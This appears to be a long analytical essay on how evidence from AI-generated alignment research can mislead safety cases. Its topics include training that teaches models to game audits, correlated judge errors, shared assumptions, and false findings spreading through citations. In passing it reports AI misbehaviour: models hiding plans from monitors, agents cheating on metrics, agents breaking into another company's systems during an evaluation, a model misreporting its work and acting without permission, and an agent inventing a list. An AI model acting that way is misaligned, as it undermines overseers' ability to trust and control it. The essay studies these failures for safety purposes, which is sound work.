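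Training is different because it changes the model that every later test measures. Suppose an audit passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. The team then applies an unvalidated training method before the audit. There is a 30% chance that the method only teaches an unsafe model to behave well in audits, in which case 60% of unsafe models pass. Overall, 25% of unsafe models pass (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%), and a pass cuts the odds by a factor of only 3.6.

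These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. The safety case may cite only the audit, but the training method still makes that audit weaker evidence. If the method works as intended, the model is also more likely to be safe, but nobody has checked that it does. So the distinction between a safeguard and evidence applies to something the team can remove, but does not apply to something that changes the model the team is testing.

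Published results already have this problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

A laboratory can protect some of its evidence by keeping it away from training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it during training, because otherwise the model may learn to hide its plans from the monitors that read this reasoning. OpenAI also recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Chen and colleagues similarly rejected training data that made Opus 4.8 better at noticing tests.

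The other option is to reserve an audit that nobody uses for training or for choosing between methods. If the model fails this audit and the team adjusts the model until it passes, the audit has been used to choose the model, and the team needs a new one. Anyone who wants to use an unvalidated training method as "just a safeguard" should therefore have to keep a copy of the model from before the change and compare the two versions on a reserved audit. A team that does this has already done much of the validation that the scheme would have required.

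### Evaluation tools that AI builds or repairs

In the August version, Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are judged against an objective benchmark rather than by a fallible human. But people still had to judge whether each candidate benchmark was good enough, and they inspected only about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting one. If 5% of a benchmark's examples are faulty, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 28% of the time. That risk is probably acceptable for an experiment on small models, where several benchmarks have to agree, but not for a test that could decide a release.

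AI now does much of the work around such tests. In this experiment, Claude models invented the audit scenarios, graded the conversations, reviewed the agents' code and searched for cheating. Chen and colleagues also want to build a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. OpenAI describes the need for this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When employees began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited use.

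A model's repairs to existing tests are harder to notice than new tests it writes. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that staff, under time pressure, used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, and that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. Anthropic didn't think this was a significant danger with Opus 4.6. But even a model with no bad intentions could fix a crashing test in a way that skips the cases that were hardest to grade.

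A repair to an evaluation is harder to check than a repair to ordinary software, because nobody knows the right score in advance. If the repair raises the score, it could be a correction or a new fault. A reviewer can check by running the old and new versions on the same stored transcripts and reading every case where the verdict changed. If a repaired grader changes its verdict on 60 of 2,000 transcripts, the reviewer can read those 60 in an afternoon. If 55 of the changes are from fail to pass, the reviewer should want a convincing explanation before using the new version.

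That method misses cases that both versions get wrong, so the team should also run a positive control, as Kaur recommends. The model that is about to take the test shouldn't repair it. A laboratory with no practical alternative should at least treat the repair as a change to measurement and have someone else replicate the result. Any mistake that gets through will affect later studies that use the test.

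Expert review helps less here than one might expect. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong or biased impressions. The agents also sometimes cheated when told to raise a score, and often misunderstood the purpose of the task behind the metric. Three cases from one organisation aren't much evidence, but they suggest that an expert's reading of the logs shouldn't count as a check unless the expert was looking for something specific, such as the changed verdicts above.

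AI can test some safeguards with results that are much easier to verify. OpenAI directs teams of its strongest models to try to escape the systems that contain them, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. If a model reaches the internet, the records show the connection, so nobody needs to trust the model's explanation. If it doesn't get out, the containment may be good, or the model may not have tried hard enough. The laboratory can act on a successful escape at once, but it needs evidence about the model's effort and ability before it uses a failed attempt in a safety case.

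### What developers require before going ahead

Developers' rules on evidence now cover more of a model's development than they used to. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, while a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. These requirements depended on how dangerous a model could be, not on how well aligned it was. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

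The rewrite followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Evidently, a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". Under the tier scheme, continuing to train a very capable model had become a high-stakes decision in its own right.

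On September 28, OpenAI made this more general in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines are early, and OpenAI expects to change them. The Indian Express points out that they apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment.

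The post of November 18 covers the later steps. OpenAI distinguishes a research stage, in which models work only in sandboxes, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Early on, when there is less evidence that a model is aligned, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains access to more people and systems, OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment.

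OpenAI's stages resemble the tier scheme in that a result good enough for running a model in a sandbox isn't automatically good enough for releasing it. However, the stages grade models, while the tiers grade uses of findings. A model in the research stage can still produce a finding that somebody uses to justify releasing a different model.

Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 to center on published Risk Reports and a safety roadmap. A Risk Report is closer to an overall safety assessment than a single test result, so how strong its evidence is depends on the research behind it.

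None of the requirements described here depends on whether a person or an AI agent produced the evidence. OpenAI's recommendation to check training data both with agents and by hand comes closest, but it only adds a human check to AI work and doesn't set a standard for it. There is a case for treating all evidence alike, since replication supports a result whoever ran the first experiment, but the rules don't clearly require replication. Agents are very good at writing reports, so if the documentation cites an agent's finding that some training method reduces deception, a reviewer could accept it because the report is well written.

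Alignment results can also stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The earlier comparison of losses supports cancelling on such evidence even if the tests are imperfect.

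### What a safety case has to show

Cotra thinks the discussion about verifying safety cases is premature. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague and high-level for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. In her view, concrete evidence is missing, and companies and outside investigators should produce it and publish it in enough detail for other scientists to form their own view. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on the investigators' judgement on every difficult question.

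Cotra has a professional interest in such investigations because she works on them at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She is also open about their limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Her argument is particularly relevant to AI-generated findings, but publishing every log wouldn't be enough if the researchers at Arcadia Impact couldn't interpret logs from their own runs. It would be more useful to publish the claim, the test that could have refuted it, the number of attempts and the data needed to repeat the test.

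OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine more of its evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will have access to internal models and, where an evaluation needs it, to training data and source code. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training. This could catch a bad measurement before it affects many decisions, although OpenAI still chooses the evaluators and how to respond to their results.

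A safety case needs an argument as well as good evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those that engineers have used for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. They complain that some AI safety cases put evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. For an alignment finding, that explanation is the difficult part. For example, a developer who cites "the model scored 65% on a Petri audit" as evidence that "the model won't deceive its users" has to explain why behaviour in invented conversations predicts behaviour in real ones.

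More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for tending to write the safety argument at the end, so that a model counts as safe to deploy because testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not just because it didn't fail in tests. A proper safety case starts with the hazards, meaning the ways the system could cause harm. It records how the developers assessed and controlled each hazard and what level of risk they considered acceptable, and they keep it up to date until they retire the system. Otherwise it can turn into "paper safety", a document people write to justify a decision they have already made.

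Engineers understand why an engine works much better than AI developers understand why a model behaves as it does, so a careful record of training decisions proves less about a model than a comparable record proves about an engine. That is not a good reason to leave the record out, because the same lack of understanding also makes the final tests harder to interpret.

If Feakins and colleagues are right, a team can't keep an unvalidated training method out of the safety case by not citing it, because choosing that method was one of the decisions that shaped the model. In a safety case for a version of Opus 4.8 trained on Sonnet 5's examples, the team would have to state which hazards the examples were supposed to reduce, that Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, what the fresh audit found and how the training affected the model's other abilities. The team would also have to explain how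 the company would notice after release that the training had failed, and what it would do then. This would be much easier for sycophancy than for a model that behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching.

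## Errors that spread through shared assumptions

Suppose an agent reports that lies a model is told to tell look the same inside the model as lies it chooses to tell. Nobody has checked this finding, so nobody may cite it in a safety case. The safety case instead cites three deception detectors whose results other teams have replicated. But all the teams tested the detectors only on models instructed to lie. The detectors are evidence about a scheming model only if the unchecked finding is true, so the safety case depends on that finding without mentioning it.

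This is a form of leakage, in which an unvalidated finding influences a decision that its tier bars it from. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal it. Replication doesn't help either, because teams that use the same kind of test model can't refute the assumption behind it. The top tier requires an expert to examine the step from the proxy to the safety claim, and that expert should notice the problem unless they also take the resemblance for granted.

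### How sound papers can give a wrong total

Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure. Unlike the failures in their arguments described earlier, it doesn't require a mistake within any single piece of research. Every paper can be right about its own uncertainty, and the overall safety assessment can still be far too confident because the person adding up the evidence treats linked uncertainties as independent.

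They name three sources of these links:

- **The agents.** Copies of a model have the same weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.
- **The human reviewers.** People have blind spots in common, so a second reviewer tends to miss what the first one missed.
- **The research process.** Papers often rely on the same assumptions, methods and concepts, whoever does the work.

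Some links are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others are much harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when every pair looks independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records as a third result whether they match, knowing one result doesn't help predict another, but any two determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs would miss this kind of link.

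Links between errors in different papers can also appear suddenly. Many papers might assume that models can't deliberately steer their own training, which is called gradient hacking. If the next model learns to do it, all of those papers fail together.

The problem gets worse as the amount of evidence grows. A laboratory could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but it would then be trusting the agent's judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has learned. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, which would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read and fewer links to trace. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if the original papers all made the same mistaken assumption,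 the new studies would probably score best by making it too.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume that the right way to understand how agents behave is the "persona selection model", which is roughly the idea that training selects one character from the many a language model has learned to play. Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on the example, so the ones below are invented.

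Before the papers, the chance that the model is scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper gives the result "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model isn't scheming and 0.3 if it is, so each "safe" result divides the odds of scheming by three. If the papers are independent, ten such results divide the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance of scheming falls to about 4 in a million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every paper gives the result "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the model is like. The probability of ten "safe" results is then:

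- 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, if the model isn't scheming
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035, if it is

The results are only ten times more likely if the model isn't scheming, so the odds that it is scheming fall from 1:4 to about 1:40. That is a probability of about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times the first answer.

| "Safe" results | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
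|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

*n* "safe" results multiply the odds by 0.9/3ⁿ + 0.1. The first term quickly shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but the 0.1 remains, so the agents can't improve the odds by more than a factor of ten, however many papers of this kind they write.

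A simpler calculation gives the same answer. After ten "safe" results, the chance that the assumption is false is about 12%, slightly higher than before, because unanimous "safe" results are more likely if the assumption is false. In that case the papers provide no evidence, and the chance of scheming is still 20%. The chance of both a false assumption and scheming is therefore about 12% of 20%, or 2.4%.

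Almost all of the remaining risk therefore comes from the assumption, so it is the thing to test. The imperfect check from the earlier examples misses 10% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. If the assumption passes this check, the chance that it is false drops from 10% to about 1.2%, and the chance of scheming drops to about 0.3%. An eleventh paper, by contrast, would lower the chance of scheming by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

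The example is extreme because a false assumption makes the papers worthless. Suppose it only weakens them, so that a scheming model gets the result "safe" with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. Ten papers then reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.04%. That is still a hundred times the chance with independent papers, but writing more papers that share the assumption would be of some use.

### How often models make the same mistake

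Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors in AI-written alignment research are linked. Researchers have measured it for simpler tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions and judgements about which of two replies is better.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

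Shared errors affect how well one model can grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. AI judges also favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen had answered 71% of questions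 correctly and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

More recent work converts these overlaps into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from a hundred people counted as the right answer for each item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

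All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, rather than the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Some of the items are ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges.

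The models Kohli tested are now fairly old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies where the better one is known. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors were even more closely correlated than those of Kohli's panel:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
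|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Hossain and colleagues warn that the last column measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a panel's majority vote. On a second dataset, which developers use for safety training, the three newest models averaged 71% accuracy individually, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

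The finding also holds outside tests of everyday language. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, and the best single model was right 90% of the time.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that repeated checks err independently, so two checks that each miss 10% of false findings left a 0.5% chance of error. If AI reviewers do both checks and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the second reviewer misses about 60% of the false findings that got past the first, and the chance of error after both checks rises to nearly 3%. The correlation comes from judging chat replies, so this is only a guess at the size of the effect in research. A research question has far more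 possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice one, which should make agreement by chance rarer. But agents working on research tend to read the same literature, which could lead them to the same wrong answer.

### Agents that settle on the same idea

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents without assigned starting points soon converged on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and tracking how evenly the ideas were spread. According to Anthropic, the agents that converged made much less progress than agents given different starting points, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

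In August, Chen and colleagues found what they call a "method monoculture". For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The agents read the same literature survey and saw each other's results, so these figures don't prove that agents working independently would all choose the same method. The agents could also change methods, and they switched to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty once it was doing better. Their ideas weren't unusually conventional compared with human ones either. A language model rated the winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking at 39 and 42 for novelty, and the human ideas at 36 and 41.

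Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team explored and how well it scored, so convergence did little visible harm to the search itself. Convergence matters more when someone counts the results as evidence. Suppose that training a model on its own answers only teaches it to recognise the kind of question used in sycophancy tests. Nearly every method in the sycophancy run would have this fault, so 150 successes would be little better evidence than one.

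A laboratory can make agents search for more novel methods. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted a method only if a language model judged it novel enough, which raised the winning methods' novelty ratings to 64 and 66. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to establish whether novelty helps, but they suggest that a second, quite different method is often available with little loss of performance.

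### Using different models

The simplest remedy is to have another company's model check the work, but the evidence is discouraging. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues likewise found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes also helped little. The best stable method Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

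Mixing strong and weak models works better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones, so adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the panel's worth. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. On the first dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three newest models (91.5% against 93.3%), but on the safety dataset it was more accurate (71% against 68%). A laboratory could therefore use weaker models to flag cases for a person to review, without counting those models' votes. This may work less well for research papers, since a weak model might object only because it hasn't understood the argument.

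*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error made by every member of a panel shifts the average score without causing disagreement, so agreement within the panel can't reveal it. A low measured correlation isn't reliable reassurance either. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote gets worse.

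They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. An alignment laboratory could use the false findings that it plants in its reviewers' queue. It would give the same planted findings to several models and a few people, then count how many each reviewer misses and how often two reviewers miss the same ones. This would measure shared blind spots on the sort of work the reviewers check, although only for errors that somebody knew how to plant.

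### Using different methods and people

Using different methods addresses the problem more directly, provided they don't all rely on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that layering several techniques adds no protection over using one if they all fail in the same circumstances. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far the failures overlap.

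The same applies to evidence. Suppose five of the ten papers depend on one assumption and five on another, each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the two are independent. Ten "safe" results then reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.3%, compared with 2.4% when all ten depend on the same assumption. But if there is a 3% chance that both assumptions are false together, the figure is about 0.8%. A probe and a behavioural test look like very different methods, but both can fail against a model that can detect that it is being tested and control what it reveals.

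Reviewers should therefore judge how varied the evidence is by what each method assumes. For every important assumption, they can ask for at least one piece of evidence that would still hold if that assumption were false. In the opening example, that means a study of models that lied without being told to. A fourth detector tested on lies that models were told to tell wouldn't count, however unusual its design.

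Human replication might help because people and models have different blind spots. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison favors people, because the same annotators also supplied the answers counted as correct. Kohli also drew labels at random from the whole pool without tracking individuals, which would hide any habits particular people have. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models together would do better.

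Human replication is worth more when the replicator designs a new test from the claim alone, before reading how the agent tested it. This takes longer than rerunning the code, so a laboratory could reserve it for claims that several pieces of evidence depend on.

### Mapping the dependence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which Bowkis and colleagues cite, proposes that people preparing a safety case use Bayesian networks to represent these links explicitly. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain claim, arrows to whatever depends on it, and a table of probabilities for each node. The ten-paper example would have one node for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the assumption is true, and one for each of the ten results. Arrows would run from each of the first two nodes to every result. Calculating the probability of scheming from this network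 gives the 2.4%.

The calculation is easy once the diagram exists, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. The resulting risk is 0.25% if the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and 7% if it has a 30% chance. Nobody can measure that chance for a claim such as "lies on request resemble lies by choice", so the network can't give a trustworthy estimate of the risk. It can still show which assumption matters most and so what to check next.

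The network also leaves out any link that nobody has thought of. One partial fix is to add a node for an unknown flaw that would affect all the evidence, with a probability well above zero. This stops the total from falling to 4 in a million just because the agents have written more papers.

The tier scheme doesn't allow a top-tier decision to rest on a single finding, and the same reasoning should apply to assumptions. A reviewer would list every assumption that all the cited evidence depends on and require each to meet the top tier's standard of validation. For the three detectors, someone would have to test whether lies a model is asked to tell look like lies it chooses to tell. If nobody can think of such a test, the reviewer should reject that use of the findings.

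This rule would block every release if it applied to every assumption, because all evidence from testing assumes that behaviour in tests is related to behaviour after release. Where an assumption is unavoidable, the safety case should state it and give a rough range for the chance that it is false. The calculated risk shouldn't be lower than that range allows.

### Whether human research is any better

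Human researchers share assumptions too. As Bowkis and colleagues note, physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Even on Kohli's generous figures, ten human judges count as fewer than six independent ones. A laboratory that would accept ten papers from people who trained in the same few departments has no obvious reason to refuse ten from an AI system.

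This problem could be worse in research done by AI, because a laboratory may run hundreds of studies with copies of one model, whereas human scientists have different educations and rivals motivated to prove them wrong. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' answers on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. But a laboratory can give agents different starting points in an afternoon and test one model thousands of times to map its blind spots, neither of which is possible with a field of human scientists.

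An experiment could settle much of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the agents can't have seen them. Researchers could choose questions where the tempting answer turned out to be wrong, and give them to separate teams of agents and of people, with no forum or shared survey. Whenever two teams both got a question wrong, the researchers would record whether they reached the same wrong conclusion. AI research would be more prone to shared errors than human research if pairs of AI teams reached the same wrong conclusion clearly more often than pairs of equally accurate human teams. Matching the teams on accuracy matters because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

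The researchers should repeat the test with AI teams built on different companies' models, since a high rate of coinciding errors among copies of one model would be unsurprising and easier to fix. Even if AI teams' errors coincided only as often as human teams' errors, the volume of AI research would still be a concern. A laboratory that produced a thousand papers on a question would seem to have much stronger evidence than a field that produced ten, although the same limit would apply to what either could prove.

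## Errors that spread through follow-on work

Studies that share an assumption can all be wrong even if none of them uses the others' results. A false finding can also spread more directly, when later studies build on it. These studies can carry it from exploration to a release decision in three main ways. They may cite it until it seems established, turn it into a tool, metric or dataset, or use it to choose which questions to test.

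The hypothetical deception probe, which flagged 94% of the lies that a small model told on request, can take all three. Suppose the probe detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, so it misses lies that a model tells without being instructed to, and nobody has noticed.

### Citing a finding until it reads as established

A second agent accurately cites the report as finding that a probe caught 94% of instructed lies in one small model. An agent writing a literature survey shortens this to "probes detect deception". A third agent cites the survey and designs a monitor around such a probe. Another team replicates the third agent's main result, that the monitor is cheap enough to run on every conversation. The safety case then cites the replicated study as evidence that the company can detect deception. The replication was sound, but it tested the monitor's cost, not whether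 the probe works.

Human scientists do this too. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it. He then used network analysis, much as a search engine does with web pages, to find which papers had become authorities.

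Four of the authorities, all from the same laboratory, reported original data that supported the claim. Another six papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Nobody refuted the critical papers, but other authors mostly ignored them over the next 12 years.

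Much of the claim's authority came from papers with no data on it. Of the citation chains between papers, 63% pass through a single review article, and 95% pass through four reviews by one research group. Some authors also restated guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it to state, without qualification, that the deposits come first.

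Greenberg studied one claim in his own specialty and didn't test whether it was true, but similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers on a type of lung surgery, in which the article that questioned the operation's effectiveness was cited only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two of these statistics through citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. People tend to map a claim's citations when they already doubt the claim, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

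AI agents could do better than people, because an agent can easily open the original report every time. But many agents work from summaries, which can mislead by leaving something out. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a database of about 1.4 billion claims that language models extracted from scientific papers for research agents to use. An audit of 100 papers found a hallucination rate of 0.97%, but it didn't measure omissions, such as dropping "when told to lie" from the probe's report.

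Agents can also take another agent's mistake as fact when no citation is involved. In mid-2025, four agents in an experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list that it had made up. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the four spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. The agents kept reading in their stored notes that the list was real. This is one anecdote about models that are now old, but the same mechanism is plausible for newer ones.

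### Turning a finding into a tool, metric or dataset

Errors that spread through citations can at least be traced. An error in a tool can spread further, because people who use the tool often don't think of it as a claim.

In the earlier example, a reviewer let an agent label 20,000 answers with the probe, provided that a person labelled 300 of them by hand. That condition protected only that study. The 20,000 labels stay on the laboratory's servers, and another agent might use them to train a faster classifier without looking at the 300 hand labels. A third agent could then use the classifier to score training methods. By then the score has a name like "deception rate", which doesn't indicate that it counts only lies a model was told to tell.

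People still design most alignment metrics, such as the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiment. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design their own metrics, they will probably introduce flaws that are hard to spot, and each flaw will affect all the research that optimises against the metric.

Optimisation makes the flaw more harmful. In an invented example with 1,000 test answers, the classifier flags 94% of the lies a model was instructed to tell. It flags only 3% of the lies the model chose to tell, the same rate as for honest answers.

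| Model | Instructed lies | Chosen lies | Total lies | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 121 |
| After method A | 50 | 50 | 100 | 76 |
| After method B | 10 | 100 | 110 | 39 |

Method A is better because it leaves fewer lies and halves the kind that matters most. But method B gets a much better score, so agents searching for a method will choose it. Another team can then repeat the training, measure the same drop from 121 to 39 and report a successful replication. The safety case cites the replicated method as proof that training reduced deception by two thirds, even though the training did nothing to reduce the lies the model chooses to tell.

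Greenberg found a similar loop. Researchers who believed the amyloid claim developed models of the human disease, using animals and cell cultures that overproduced the protein. To justify these models, they cited original data 32 times, and 31 of those citations went to the four supportive papers. Other authors then cited the models in support of the claim. Five of the ten most authoritative papers described such models, although a model engineered to overproduce the protein is not evidence that it builds up in patients' muscles.

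### Deciding what gets tested

A finding can also affect a decision by determining which experiments anyone runs. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system in which teams of agents share a forum, a log of every experiment, the best model so far and lists of dead ends. All the agents read the forum before proposing experiments. This saves them from repeating failures, but a wrong entry in a list of dead ends could keep every team away from a good question.

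Suppose agents use the probe to quickly scan for ten kinds of deception and choose five for careful study. The probe detects almost none of the lies that models tell to avoid being shut down, because nobody instructs models to tell them. That kind of deception therefore ranks last and isn't studied. The five studies are excellent, other teams replicate them, and none finds a problem.

This example assumes a 20% chance that the model has one serious kind of deception, which is equally likely to be any of the ten, and that a careful study would always find it. If the team had picked the five kinds at random, clean results would reduce the chance to about 11%. But if the probe misses the serious kind, whichever it is, the scan will always leave that kind out. The chance then stays at 20% after five clean results, because the studies, though all correct, provide no evidence about the problem.

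The tier scheme's rule about abandoning a line of research may not cover this, because nobody decides to abandon the question; it just ranks sixth or lower every time. A laboratory could reserve some tests in each round for questions chosen without the agents' scores. These tests would be less productive on average but would sometimes reach the questions that a faulty score hides.

Funding decisions can have the same effect on research done by people. Greenberg obtained nine research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health on the amyloid claim, and found biased or invented support in eight. One proposal justified its "focused investigation" of the protein by stating that the protein accumulates early in the disease. It cited two papers, but one had offered this only as a hypothesis and the other had called it likely. Greenberg had requested 27 proposals, so the proportion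 might be different in the full set.

### A safety case that never cites the probe

The safety case now contains three reassuring statements: the company can detect deception cheaply, its training method reduced deception by two thirds, and five careful studies found no deception. Each cites work that another team has replicated, and the references don't include the original report on the probe.

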